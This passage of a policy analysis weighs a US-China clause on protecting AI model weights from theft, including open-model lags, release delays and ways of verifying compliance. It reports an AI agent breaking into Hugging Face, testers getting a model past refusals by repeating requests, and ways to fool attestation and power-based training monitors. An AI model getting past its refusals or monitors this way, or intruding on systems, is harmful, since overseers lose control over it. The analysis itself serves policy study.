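The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is narrower but more precise about what a government has to build. It opened for signature in March 1980 and took effect in 1987, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*. At first it mainly protected material in international transport. An amendment adopted in 2005 extended it to material and facilities inside each country.

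Under the amended text, published by the UK government, responsibility for protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". Each government must pass laws, name an authority to apply them and follow 12 principles, as EU Monitor summarises, but it still chooses its own fences, guards and inspectors. The amendment also expanded cooperation on what the UN's *Amendments to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) calls "rapid measures" to find and recover stolen material. An AI clause could copy most of this structure, including the restriction to peaceful uses, which excludes military stocks.

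Unlike nuclear material, model weights can be copied. If somebody steals two kilograms of plutonium, the owner can discover the loss by weighing what is left, and the danger ends if police find the plutonium. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and police who seize his copy can't know whether he made another. Border guards can look for radiation, but weights can cross a border over the internet in a few hours. A duty to "account for" weights would therefore have to mean tracking who could have copied the files, and a duty to "recover" them would mostly mean warning possible victims.

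The danger also changes faster with AI than with nuclear material. Plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in 20 years as it is today, while a model that is exceptional this year may be ordinary in two years. This helps drafters, because companies may accept expensive duties more readily if the duties end once equally capable models are available to everyone. But it also makes a slow treaty nearly useless. The nuclear amendment came into force only in May 2016, almost 11 years after governments adopted it, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2016). A joint statement with a few pages of agreed measures could be ready in months.

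### A weak clause and a strong one

Both of the following versions are illustrations. Neither government has proposed them, and the numbers are only there to show where numbers would go.

Weak version:

> In accordance with its own laws, each side will take appropriate measures to protect advanced AI models from theft and from diversion to non-state actors.

Strong version:

> 1. A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, unless tests show that it gives no serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. Smaller models that do give such help, and altered copies of any covered model, are also covered. Models with published weights and models held for military or intelligence purposes are not covered.
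> 2. Each side will require every holder of a covered model's weights to protect them against criminal groups, terrorists and insiders, including bribed experts.
> 3. Holders will register all copies and have two people approve each new one. They will limit outgoing data, other than answers to users, so that removing the smallest useful copy would take at least a year.
> 4. Developers, resellers and cloud companies will identify their large customers and refuse to serve those on an agreed list.
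> 5. Each side will notify the other within 48 hours of learning that an unauthorised person has obtained a covered model's weights.
> 6. If one side believes the other is not enforcing these duties, the two will meet within 30 days. If they do not agree on a remedy, either may suspend the exchange of testing methods.

Almost everyone could accept the weak version. It resembles Resolution 1540 without its details, and both governments could say they already comply. MacCarthy and Schonander could treat it as a parallel measure. It would also suit the September agreements, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) classifies as voluntary confidence-building rather than arms control. McGuire could tolerate it as long as nobody used it to delay chip controls. It would disappoint people who want written commitments, because a company with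 bad security would not have to change anything.

The strong version would suit Lee and Hedlin, who want firm domestic duties before the governments rely on an incident channel. Elmgren and Koh would probably like the notice but prefer to keep it voluntary. MacCarthy and Schonander might support the second and third points as domestic rules in both countries, though the sixth point turns those rules into the kind of bargain the two want to avoid. R Street would object to anything enforceable. Plan A and the MIRI draft could accept it as a first step, but it doesn't slow the development of more dangerous models.

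McGuire and others who see China as the main danger would like American companies to follow these rules immediately. They would have little trust in China to keep an agreement, and they would point out that protection against criminals won't keep out Chinese spies. The fifth point would worry them most, because Beijing would learn from it that a stolen American model was available to take.

Beijing could accept more of the strong version than Washington might expect. TC260, its standards committee, already lists the theft of weights as a risk, and the clause would not restrict China's open-weight models. An opinion article in the state-run Global Times, *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, calls for "clearly defined, mutually applicable" arrangements, including on incident reporting. It also warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to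 lock in its lead.

The fourth point would therefore cause the most trouble. China could probably sign if the agreed list contained only terrorists and convicted criminals, but it would see the clause as another export control if Washington tried to add Chinese companies that buy chips or distil American models.

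## Whether openly released models defeat the purpose

Even the strong version of the clause does not cover models with published weights, which include almost all the leading Chinese ones. Instead of bribing an engineer, a gang could therefore wait a few months and download a similar model for free. On this view, rules against theft protect each model only until someone publishes an equally capable one. Whether that makes the rules pointless depends on how long that takes and what people do in the meantime.

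### How far open models trail

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months, or 8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points. The same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time because closed models improve in jumps, so an open model may match the best closed model of four months ago and still be far behind today's.

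Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on cyberattacks in the summer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network.

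A larger gap on long tasks fits a common view among developers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models can look strong on the surface but sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark may have a commercial interest in this view. AISI's results point the same way, but AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer exercises.

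AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat by this summer. AISI warns against applying the result beyond cyber. A model that is four months behind at hacking might be two years behind at biology, or not behind at all. AISI also says the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

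Later estimates of the gap are slightly longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its cyber index. In September, Epoch had found a gap of about seven months on a test of whether models understand photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the longer estimates don't show that the gap has started to grow again.

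Developers' own figures can make the gap look smaller. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws, and a model can do well on one kind of task while being half a year behind overall.

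### How long a locked model stays special

Mythos Preview is a useful example because Anthropic announced it on a known date, 7 April 2026, and kept it from the public. Suppose a gang had copied its weights three months later, on 7 July. For each estimate, the table shows when an open model of similar ability would have been due, and how long the gang would have had the model before others could download one like it.

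| Estimate of the gap | Open match due | Gang's head start after 7 July |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability: 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 1 month |
| AISI, cyber, 2026: 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 | 1 to 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026: 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| AISI, cyber, most of 2025: 6 to 10 months | 7 October 2026 to 7 February 2027 | 3 to 7 months |

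The example assumes that an average gap applies to an unusually large jump, and that some developer will choose to publish a model that matches Mythos Preview as soon as it has one. It also counts from the day of the announcement. Anthropic must have had the model before then, so a thief who took it in March would have had a longer head start.

The four-month estimate already looks too short for this model. GLM-5.3 was still the best open model on Epoch's cyber index on 16 October, more than six months after the Mythos announcement. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's August release, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

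Guarding the weights probably keeps a closed model's cyber abilities from criminals for something like half a year, and nobody has a good figure for biological weapons. AISI calls this period "preparation time", because defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything as good. A theft would remove that time. The duty to guard weights would also shift to each newest model, so it would always cover the abilities that criminals can't yet download.

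Preparation only works if people install the fixes. The code for a fix can become public before users receive the update, and it shows attackers where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks during that gap, and that it did so for six releases at about $1,000 each. A criminal could do the same at home with a legally downloaded model.

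Biology is harder still, because six months may be enough to patch a browser but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. That time would be more useful if governments used it to tighten checks on who can buy dangerous materials.

### Refusals that the user can remove

A criminal who downloads a model also gets its safeguards, at least at first. In the evaluation MacCarthy and Schonander cited, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January, refused bioweapons requests less reliably than American models. Their article gives no refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unclear from it.

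Government tests of later Chinese models had similar results. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. This isn't purely a fault, since many people who ask such questions are biologists. The model would also help develop *exploits*, programs that use a security flaw to break into a system, and the case for refusing those requests is usually stronger.

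The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack the institutes set. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. In an exploit test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target, while those models did so in 20 tasks on average.

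But the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards and might lose the account while trying, so he may get more help from the weaker open model. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders watching it.

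Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long run of the network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Better refusals in Chinese models would help against lazy or unskilled criminals, but much less against anyone willing to retrain the model. AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily undo refusal training. Its testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a few tasks, they repeated the requests until it complied.

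CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be better than other Chinese open models at resisting *jailbreaking*, in which a user words a request to trick the model. This helps companies that offer the model to the public, but it doesn't protect against somebody who changes the weights.

A developer might do better to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for a criminal to unlock. This seems more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that writes and repairs software well will understand how to break it. A skilled user could also put some of the missing material back. AISI thinks several methods used together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that none currently guarantees safety.

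### Both countries have reasons to want open models

Open models have helped Chinese companies win users abroad who might not otherwise have trusted them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with their worldwide adoption and recognised brand, though it reduced their revenue somewhat. A foreign company can run an open Chinese model on its own computers without sending data to China or worrying that the developer will switch the model off.

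The Trump administration wants the same kind of influence for American models. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" (quoted in MacCarthy and Schonander). But the leading American companies don't publish their best models, so American businesses that want a strong open model often use a Chinese one.

MacCarthy names Airbnb, DoorDash, Perplexity, the coding application Cursor and the legal company Harvey as users of Chinese models. He also cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many models. OpenRouter's users are probably more willing than most to try a Chinese model, so the share across all American companies could be much lower. Even so, a rule that stopped Chinese open releases would raise costs for some American companies.

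Openly released models have also helped defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate. Axios reports that safeguards had stopped the leading American models from helping. Safeguards will sometimes block investigators if a model can't distinguish them from attackers.

Washington hasn't settled its own policy on open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models for cyber risk, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By August the administration appeared to be considering rules for them. An American negotiator who asked Beijing to restrict open models this autumn would have been asking for something the US had not done itself.

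### Whether Beijing is closing its models

In July, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. An earlier Reuters story, which Graham Webster of Stanford University examined in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, was more tentative. Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models, both closed and open, with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Its sources said the scope was still under discussion and it was unclear whether any limits would take effect.

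The releases that followed suggest that no ban was in force. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Alibaba had kept its best model closed in the spring, but Webster thinks that was a business decision.

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI models to the country's list of controlled technologies. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any of three conditions. ChinaTalk lists these as using at least 10²⁶ operations in training, having at least two trillion weights, and ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or training efficiency. No released Chinese model is thought to meet the training threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others meet the size threshold.

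The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the controls would reduce the risk of non-state actors or other malicious users attacking critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. This is very close to the aim Bessent announced in May, and the ministry helps run the AI dialogue. ChinaTalk thinks the rules for advanced models are mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property, so stopping criminals may be a secondary reason.

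The draft also has a large exception for open models. It wouldn't cover weights that are already public, and the ministry promised simple procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Companies therefore have a reason to publish big models before the rule is final. After that, automatic licensing might only give the ministry notice of upcoming releases, although once companies have to apply, officials could in principle hold back a particular model.

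The July claim was premature. The proposal was still a draft as of 20 November, although companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). DeepSeek's 3 December policy, which allows it to withhold a risky model's weights, also suggests that Chinese companies can still choose whether to release them.

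### Tests before release

A developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded, so a test is most useful before the weights are released. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that foreign testers can work quickly. The British and American institutes published their first results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the date it had given for releasing the weights.

However, Moonshot has no obligation to act on their findings. For a test to be binding, there would have to be agreement on which results would stop or delay a release, and Beijing is unlikely to let an American agency decide whether a Chinese company has failed. Each government could use its own testers, who would have to test the model with its refusals removed, since criminals can remove them too. Weaker testing methods would make the model appear safer.

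MacCarthy has proposed a version that Washington could enforce alone. Websites and cloud companies would host a foreign open model only if it had passed American safety tests. This would restrict businesses that use the normal download sites, but LLaMA's weights spread through a link on a message board. A gang would need only one copy from a site outside American control.

### Delaying the dangerous ones

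When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay.

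A delay that applied only to models with defined dangers would not affect most open models, which makes it easier for Beijing to accept. It would also give software makers time to fix the flaws a model finds. Z.ai claimed its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, more than 1,000 of them serious.

Two weeks is very little time to repair that many flaws, and Z.ai published the weights three days early. A company that waits longer may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. The two governments could reduce this pressure by setting the same minimum delay for everyone, perhaps three months for a model that exceeds an agreed level of hacking ability. Any fixed delay may be too short for models that could help someone make biological weapons. Xiao Qian's proposal to withhold those weights until safety research catches up suits that danger better, but it could mean never publishing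 them.

### Giving defenders a head start

During the delay, Z.ai let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. Early access lets defenders use the delay to search their own systems for flaws the model can find, before attackers have it.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in The Next Web, thinks this overstates the benefit. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Hospitals are also unlikely to be among a developer's first partners, because developers tend to pick security companies that can use the model well.

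The list of partners would be the hardest thing for the United States and China to agree on, since Washington won't give Chinese institutions its best models and neither side wants the other's spies to learn of unrepaired flaws. The two sides could share only information about flaws in open-source software that both use, and send it directly to the people who maintain that software.

### Leaving openness alone

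Brookings' advice to keep open models out of the talks is practical, because a quarrel over them could end useful work on theft and testing. The danger may also be smaller than the warnings suggest, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the joint test of Kimi K3 as a sign of this. It also quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warning that open models with hacking skills near the best would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with those models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face shortly before his warning.

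But the Kimi K3 result describes one model in July. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, an open model as good at hacking as this autumn's best closed models will be available by next spring. An agreement with no term on releases would not cover its release.

Requiring notice would be a smaller commitment for both governments than creating a power to block releases. If a company's model exceeded an agreed danger level in its own country's tests, that country's government would have to notify the other a minimum period before the company published the model. Beijing might be able to enforce this through its planned export licences. Washington would probably need a new law, because its reviews are voluntary and don't appear to cover open models.

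## How each side could check the other's compliance

A duty to give notice before a company publishes a dangerous model would be fairly easy to check, because anyone can see when the weights appear online and the other government knows whether it received a notice. Most of the other duties in the strong clause leave no public trace. If a Chinese company told Beijing that it had secured its best model, and Beijing passed this on to Washington, American officials would still have no evidence that it was true.

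### What each side could see from outside

The governments would want to check that companies protect model weights as promised, that neither state steals the other's models, that developers follow the rules on releases and customers, and that each side reports incidents. Some evidence on each of these points is available without anyone's permission.

| Duty | What the other side could observe | What would stay hidden |
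|---|---|---|
| Protect weights | Stolen copies for sale, complaints from employees, job advertisements for security staff | Who can copy the files, and whether the limits on outgoing data work |
| Don't steal models | Break-ins at its own companies, or a foreign model that closely resembles one of theirs | A copy that a spy agency keeps for its own use |
| Keep release and customer rules | When a model comes out and what it can do; whether a banned customer can open an account | Private transfers of weights, and the real users behind a reseller |
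| Report incidents | Attacks that reach its own territory, news reports, court cases | A theft that the company or its government keeps quiet |

Researchers have mostly studied how to verify other kinds of AI agreement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers how countries such as the United States and China could locate each other's AI chips, confirm that nobody was using them for a large training run, and check that a model sent for testing was the real one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers rules on models, data and code, but not necessarily rules on a company's general cybersecurity.

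Their methods suit agreements that limit training, such as Plan A or the MIRI draft. Only some of the methods fit a duty to protect weights, because that duty concerns security rather than training.

### Why cheating is hard to catch

Stealing a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't discover the theft by counting files. The thief's copy is just as hard to find. A trillion-weight model fits on a drive small enough for a desk drawer, and an unplugged drive gives off no heat or radiation. Even if an inspector searched a hundred offices and found nothing, there could be a copy in the next building. Running the model leaves more traces, but it may take only a small group of chips, which could be in almost any data centre.

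Inspecting the defences creates another problem, because an inspector who learns how a company protects its weights also learns how to steal them. To confirm that two people must approve each new copy, for example, a Chinese inspector at an American company would have to examine the approval software, watch it block a request from one person, and check that the approvers were real employees. He would then know which software to attack and which two people to bribe. The company could instead show him only a signed certificate, but that would give him little more than the company's word that it was complying.

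This dilemma is common in arms control. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could help the other side choose targets. However, knowing a missile's location didn't help anyone copy the missile.

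Private companies own most of the models and run their security systems. An American company might go to court to keep Chinese inspectors out, and it would worry about its trade secrets even if the inspectors did not want to steal model weights. It would also have to give them access to systems that belong partly to its cloud providers and chip suppliers.

A government that catches the other one stealing may be unable to prove it in public. For example, American intelligence might learn from an agent inside a Chinese ministry that the ministry has a stolen model. Beijing could identify the agent if Washington published enough detail to convince anyone, and would deny the accusation, as it has before, if Washington published less. Kimmel adds that neither side trusts the other to judge intent, which was part of the problem with the 2015 hacking pledge.

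Even without an agreement, Chinese officials can learn a fair amount about American security from public sources. American companies publish long reports on their models, their employees talk to journalists, and the evidence against Linwei Ding came out in open court. American officials can learn much less about China this way, so Washington would want formal inspections more than Beijing would. Kimmel thinks China is reluctant to offer the transparency that traditional arms control depends on.

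### Audit summaries and staged thefts

The least intrusive method is for each government to audit its own companies and send the other a summary. The summary could say how many sites the auditors visited, how many failed, what kinds of weakness they found and how long the repairs took. A thief would learn little from it as long as it named no companies. But nobody outside could check the figures, so the summary would not prove compliance. A summary that reported some failures would be more believable than one that reported none. The exchange could start as soon as both countries had auditors with the legal power to enter companies. CAISI, the American testing centre, lacks that power.

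A staged theft would show whether the defences work. A government team could try to get a dummy file the size of a model's weights out of a company's network, and the other government would learn only whether the staff caught the team and how quickly. If outgoing data were limited to one megabyte a second, as in the earlier example, staff who noticed on the third day would easily pass the test. This needs no new technology. But the result would cover only one company over one fortnight, and the government might have told its team not to try hard.

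Exercises could test the other duties. Officials could invent a theft and see whether the other side sent its notice within 48 hours. A tester could try to open a large account in the name of someone on the agreed list. These exercises would show whether staff knew the rules, but not whether a government would send an embarrassing notice about a real theft.

### Outside auditors and shared test rooms

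An auditor from a third country could see more than either government would show the other. It could visit a company, check whether the company met the agreed security standard, and report only a pass or a fail. But its notes would eventually describe the weaknesses of every leading AI company, so spies from both countries would want them. The auditor could leave its notes on site, though its employees would still remember some of what they had seen. Some companies already audit ordinary cybersecurity, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a standard and an auditor.

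Rivals have sometimes preferred to verify agreements themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks agreements among many countries, while the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly, according to Baker and colleagues.

For tests before release, Baker and colleagues describe a room that neither side controls alone. The inspecting side would supply, operate and guard the computers, so that it could trust the results. The developer's side would control the space around the room, block radio signals and search people on their way out, so that nobody could leave with the model's weights. The model would be tested inside, and perhaps only a result of "pass" or "fail" would leave the room.

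American testers could use such a room to check a Chinese model without taking a copy. A company could still cheat by submitting a safer model than the one it meant to release, although testers could later compare the two if the company published the weights. No such shared facility was ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they listed it among the things countries would need to start building early.

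### Employees and spies

Employees know whether their company follows many of its own rules. An engineer can tell an inspector whether she needs a colleague's approval to copy a file, without explaining how the approval software works. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers would be well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. They also think governments could introduce whistleblower programmes without waiting for new technology.

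A large company would find it hard to keep everyone quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Those numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering. Theft by a state would be much harder to expose through insiders, because it might involve only a few intelligence officers, whose careers depend on keeping secrets.

Financial rewards can encourage whistleblowers to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite the American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of its customers' money. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop employees from contacting an inspector, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a remedy.

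In a US-China agreement, the employee would also need legal protection. A Chinese engineer who reported a fault to an American official could be charged with leaking state secrets, and an American who reported one to a Chinese official could be charged with stealing trade secrets. The agreement could limit these reports to a short list of questions, such as whether two people actually approve each copy.

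Each side could use its intelligence agencies to check the other's compliance without the other government's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. These agencies are also the most likely to discover that a foreign ministry holds a stolen model. But they may miss a well-kept secret, or be unable to use what they find without exposing the source.

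Spying is an awkward way to check that a company protects its model weights, because the best proof of weak security would be a successful break-in. An American agency that broke into a Chinese developer's network could call it verification, but to the developer's staff it would look the same as theft.

Governments could check a developer's customers without relying as much on secret information. Wasil and colleagues describe the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check the buyers of American military equipment before approving a sale and again after delivery. A similar check could confirm that a company receiving a model's weights exists and has the data centre it claims to have. Officials would learn who the developer's customers are, but they couldn't tell whether a customer had made a second copy of the weights.

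### Asking the chip

*Attestation* lets a chip provide evidence of what it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the chip starts, *secure boot* allows only approved system software to run. That software can use the key to sign a record of the model and code on the chip, and an inspector can check the signature remotely. A related feature, *Confidential Computing*, could let the inspector run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

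Attestation could address the risk of someone copying a model's weights onto a drive. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only chips with attestation features can unlock them. A thief could still take the file but couldn't use it on other chips. This would work only if the developer never left an unencrypted copy anywhere, and attestation couldn't confirm that. It also wouldn't help against a government that had stolen the model before the system was in place.

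The evidence is reliable only if the chip is secure, because anyone who extracts its secret key can sign false records. In 2020, a graduate student using a laptop broke an Intel security feature that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's versions of such technologies in 2024. China would also have to trust chips designed by an American company, and Washington would have to trust chips from Huawei.

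Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could hack current chips, and estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a separate guard processor to existing chips. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

A government that wants to cheat can take its time opening its own chips in a laboratory, while a gang that has copied files from a network may not have the chips at all. The same encryption could therefore help protect against criminals now, even if it isn't yet good proof of compliance for a rival government.

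### Watching a data centre

The most intrusive option is to put people or instruments inside the data centre. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, whereas most other methods need years of research. They also suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and watching it closely, which fits a duty to protect weights quite well. Scher and colleagues go furthest in the MIRI draft, which would have inspectors check chip use continuously and require the owner to switch the chips off whenever the checks could not give enough assurance.

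Researchers have started to test instruments that could do some of the monitoring. A chip's power use follows a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers users. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), researchers clamped a coil around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings. Their program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen before. When they disguised training in four ways, an improved program still detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

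*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips, which makes the method cheaper but lets the chips' owner fake the data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the method reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but that detection fell to 43% for one disguise the program had not learned to recognise.

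To avoid having to guess the disguises, Kimpson recorded the current from one H200 for 23.4 hours and taught a program to recognize only the permitted work, which was answering requests and sitting idle. The program treated anything else as suspicious. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

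The weak point is the recording of the permitted work, because the inspector has to make it on the owner's chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the program missed every example of one kind of hidden training. The program gave no sign of a fault, and even a check with openly declared training didn't reveal it. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an owner who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works.

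These tests are encouraging for agreements that limit training, but power readings are little help in determining who owns a model, because a stolen model answering users would probably use power much like a legal one of the same size.

A design for monitoring the network comes closer to what a duty on weights needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device would compute *hashes* of all the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. If the inspector asked about a particular hash, the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

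The company could watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure nothing else reached the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreported one record in a thousand. They designed the device to expose hidden computing, but the same records could probably show whether a company had kept to its limit on outgoing data. The device wouldn't stop an employee from carrying data out on a drive, so the building would still need guards. It exists only as a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

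All this equipment would reveal more to a rival than the other methods do, including how many chips a company has and how heavily it uses them. It could also contain hidden microphones or transmitters. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries agree on simple, open designs and take random devices apart, but that would be a lot of work for a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Neither government will pay for inspections that cost it more than the agreement is worth. Gan modelled an agreement to pause the development of advanced AI, in which a secret breakthrough takes less time as both countries add computing power. In his example, both governments have good reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never makes sense. The inputs are illustrative, and a pause is far more ambitious than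 a duty to guard weights, but the cost of monitoring has to be weighed against the value of the agreement in both cases.

### Five inspections among twenty sites

No inspector can be everywhere, so the two sides would probably visit a random sample of sites. Imagine that China declares 20 sites that hold protected weights, that two of them break the rules, and that inspectors choose five. The chance that all five visits go to honest sites is

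(18 × 17 × 16 × 15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.55

The inspectors therefore have about a 45% chance of visiting at least one bad site. A simpler formula that Cankaya and colleagues use for large numbers of records gives 41%, because it calculates the odds as if the inspectors could pick the same site twice.

This assumes that the inspectors recognise a violation when they visit. They might not, since a company can tidy up before they arrive or hide the fault in software. The last column below shows the chance of success if inspectors notice the violation on only half of their visits to violating sites.

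| Sites inspected out of 20 | Chance of catching a violation if inspectors always notice it | Chance if they notice it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 24% |
| 10 | 76% | 44% |
| 15 | 95% | 61% |
| 20 | 100% | 75% |

The first extra visits help most. Going from five inspections to ten raises the chance of success by about 32 percentage points, but going from 15 to 20 adds only five points. Better inspectors can help more than extra visits. Ten visits by inspectors who always notice a violation are slightly better than 20 by inspectors who notice it half the time.

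Repeated inspections also help. If the inspectors draw five new sites at random each year and the same two sites keep breaking the rules, the chance of catching at least one rises from 45% to 69% after two years and 83% after three, again assuming that they always notice a violation at a site they visit. That might be enough to deter a company that would lose its licence, but it would be less likely to deter a government that expects to deny everything.

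If China hides a twenty-first site, inspectors will not find it even by visiting all 20 declared ones. They would have to locate it some other way before they could inspect it.

The US and China might be able to check each other's compliance at large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot sites that use more than about ten megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100 chips, because of their large cooling equipment. Sites a tenth of that size are harder to identify because their cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

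Purchase records can fill some of the gap. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might remain unaccounted for after more work. They say outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried hard to hide it. They don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

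For weights the difficulty is greater still. A hidden site doesn't need 10,000 chips if its purpose is to store a stolen copy.

### What carries over from nuclear inspection

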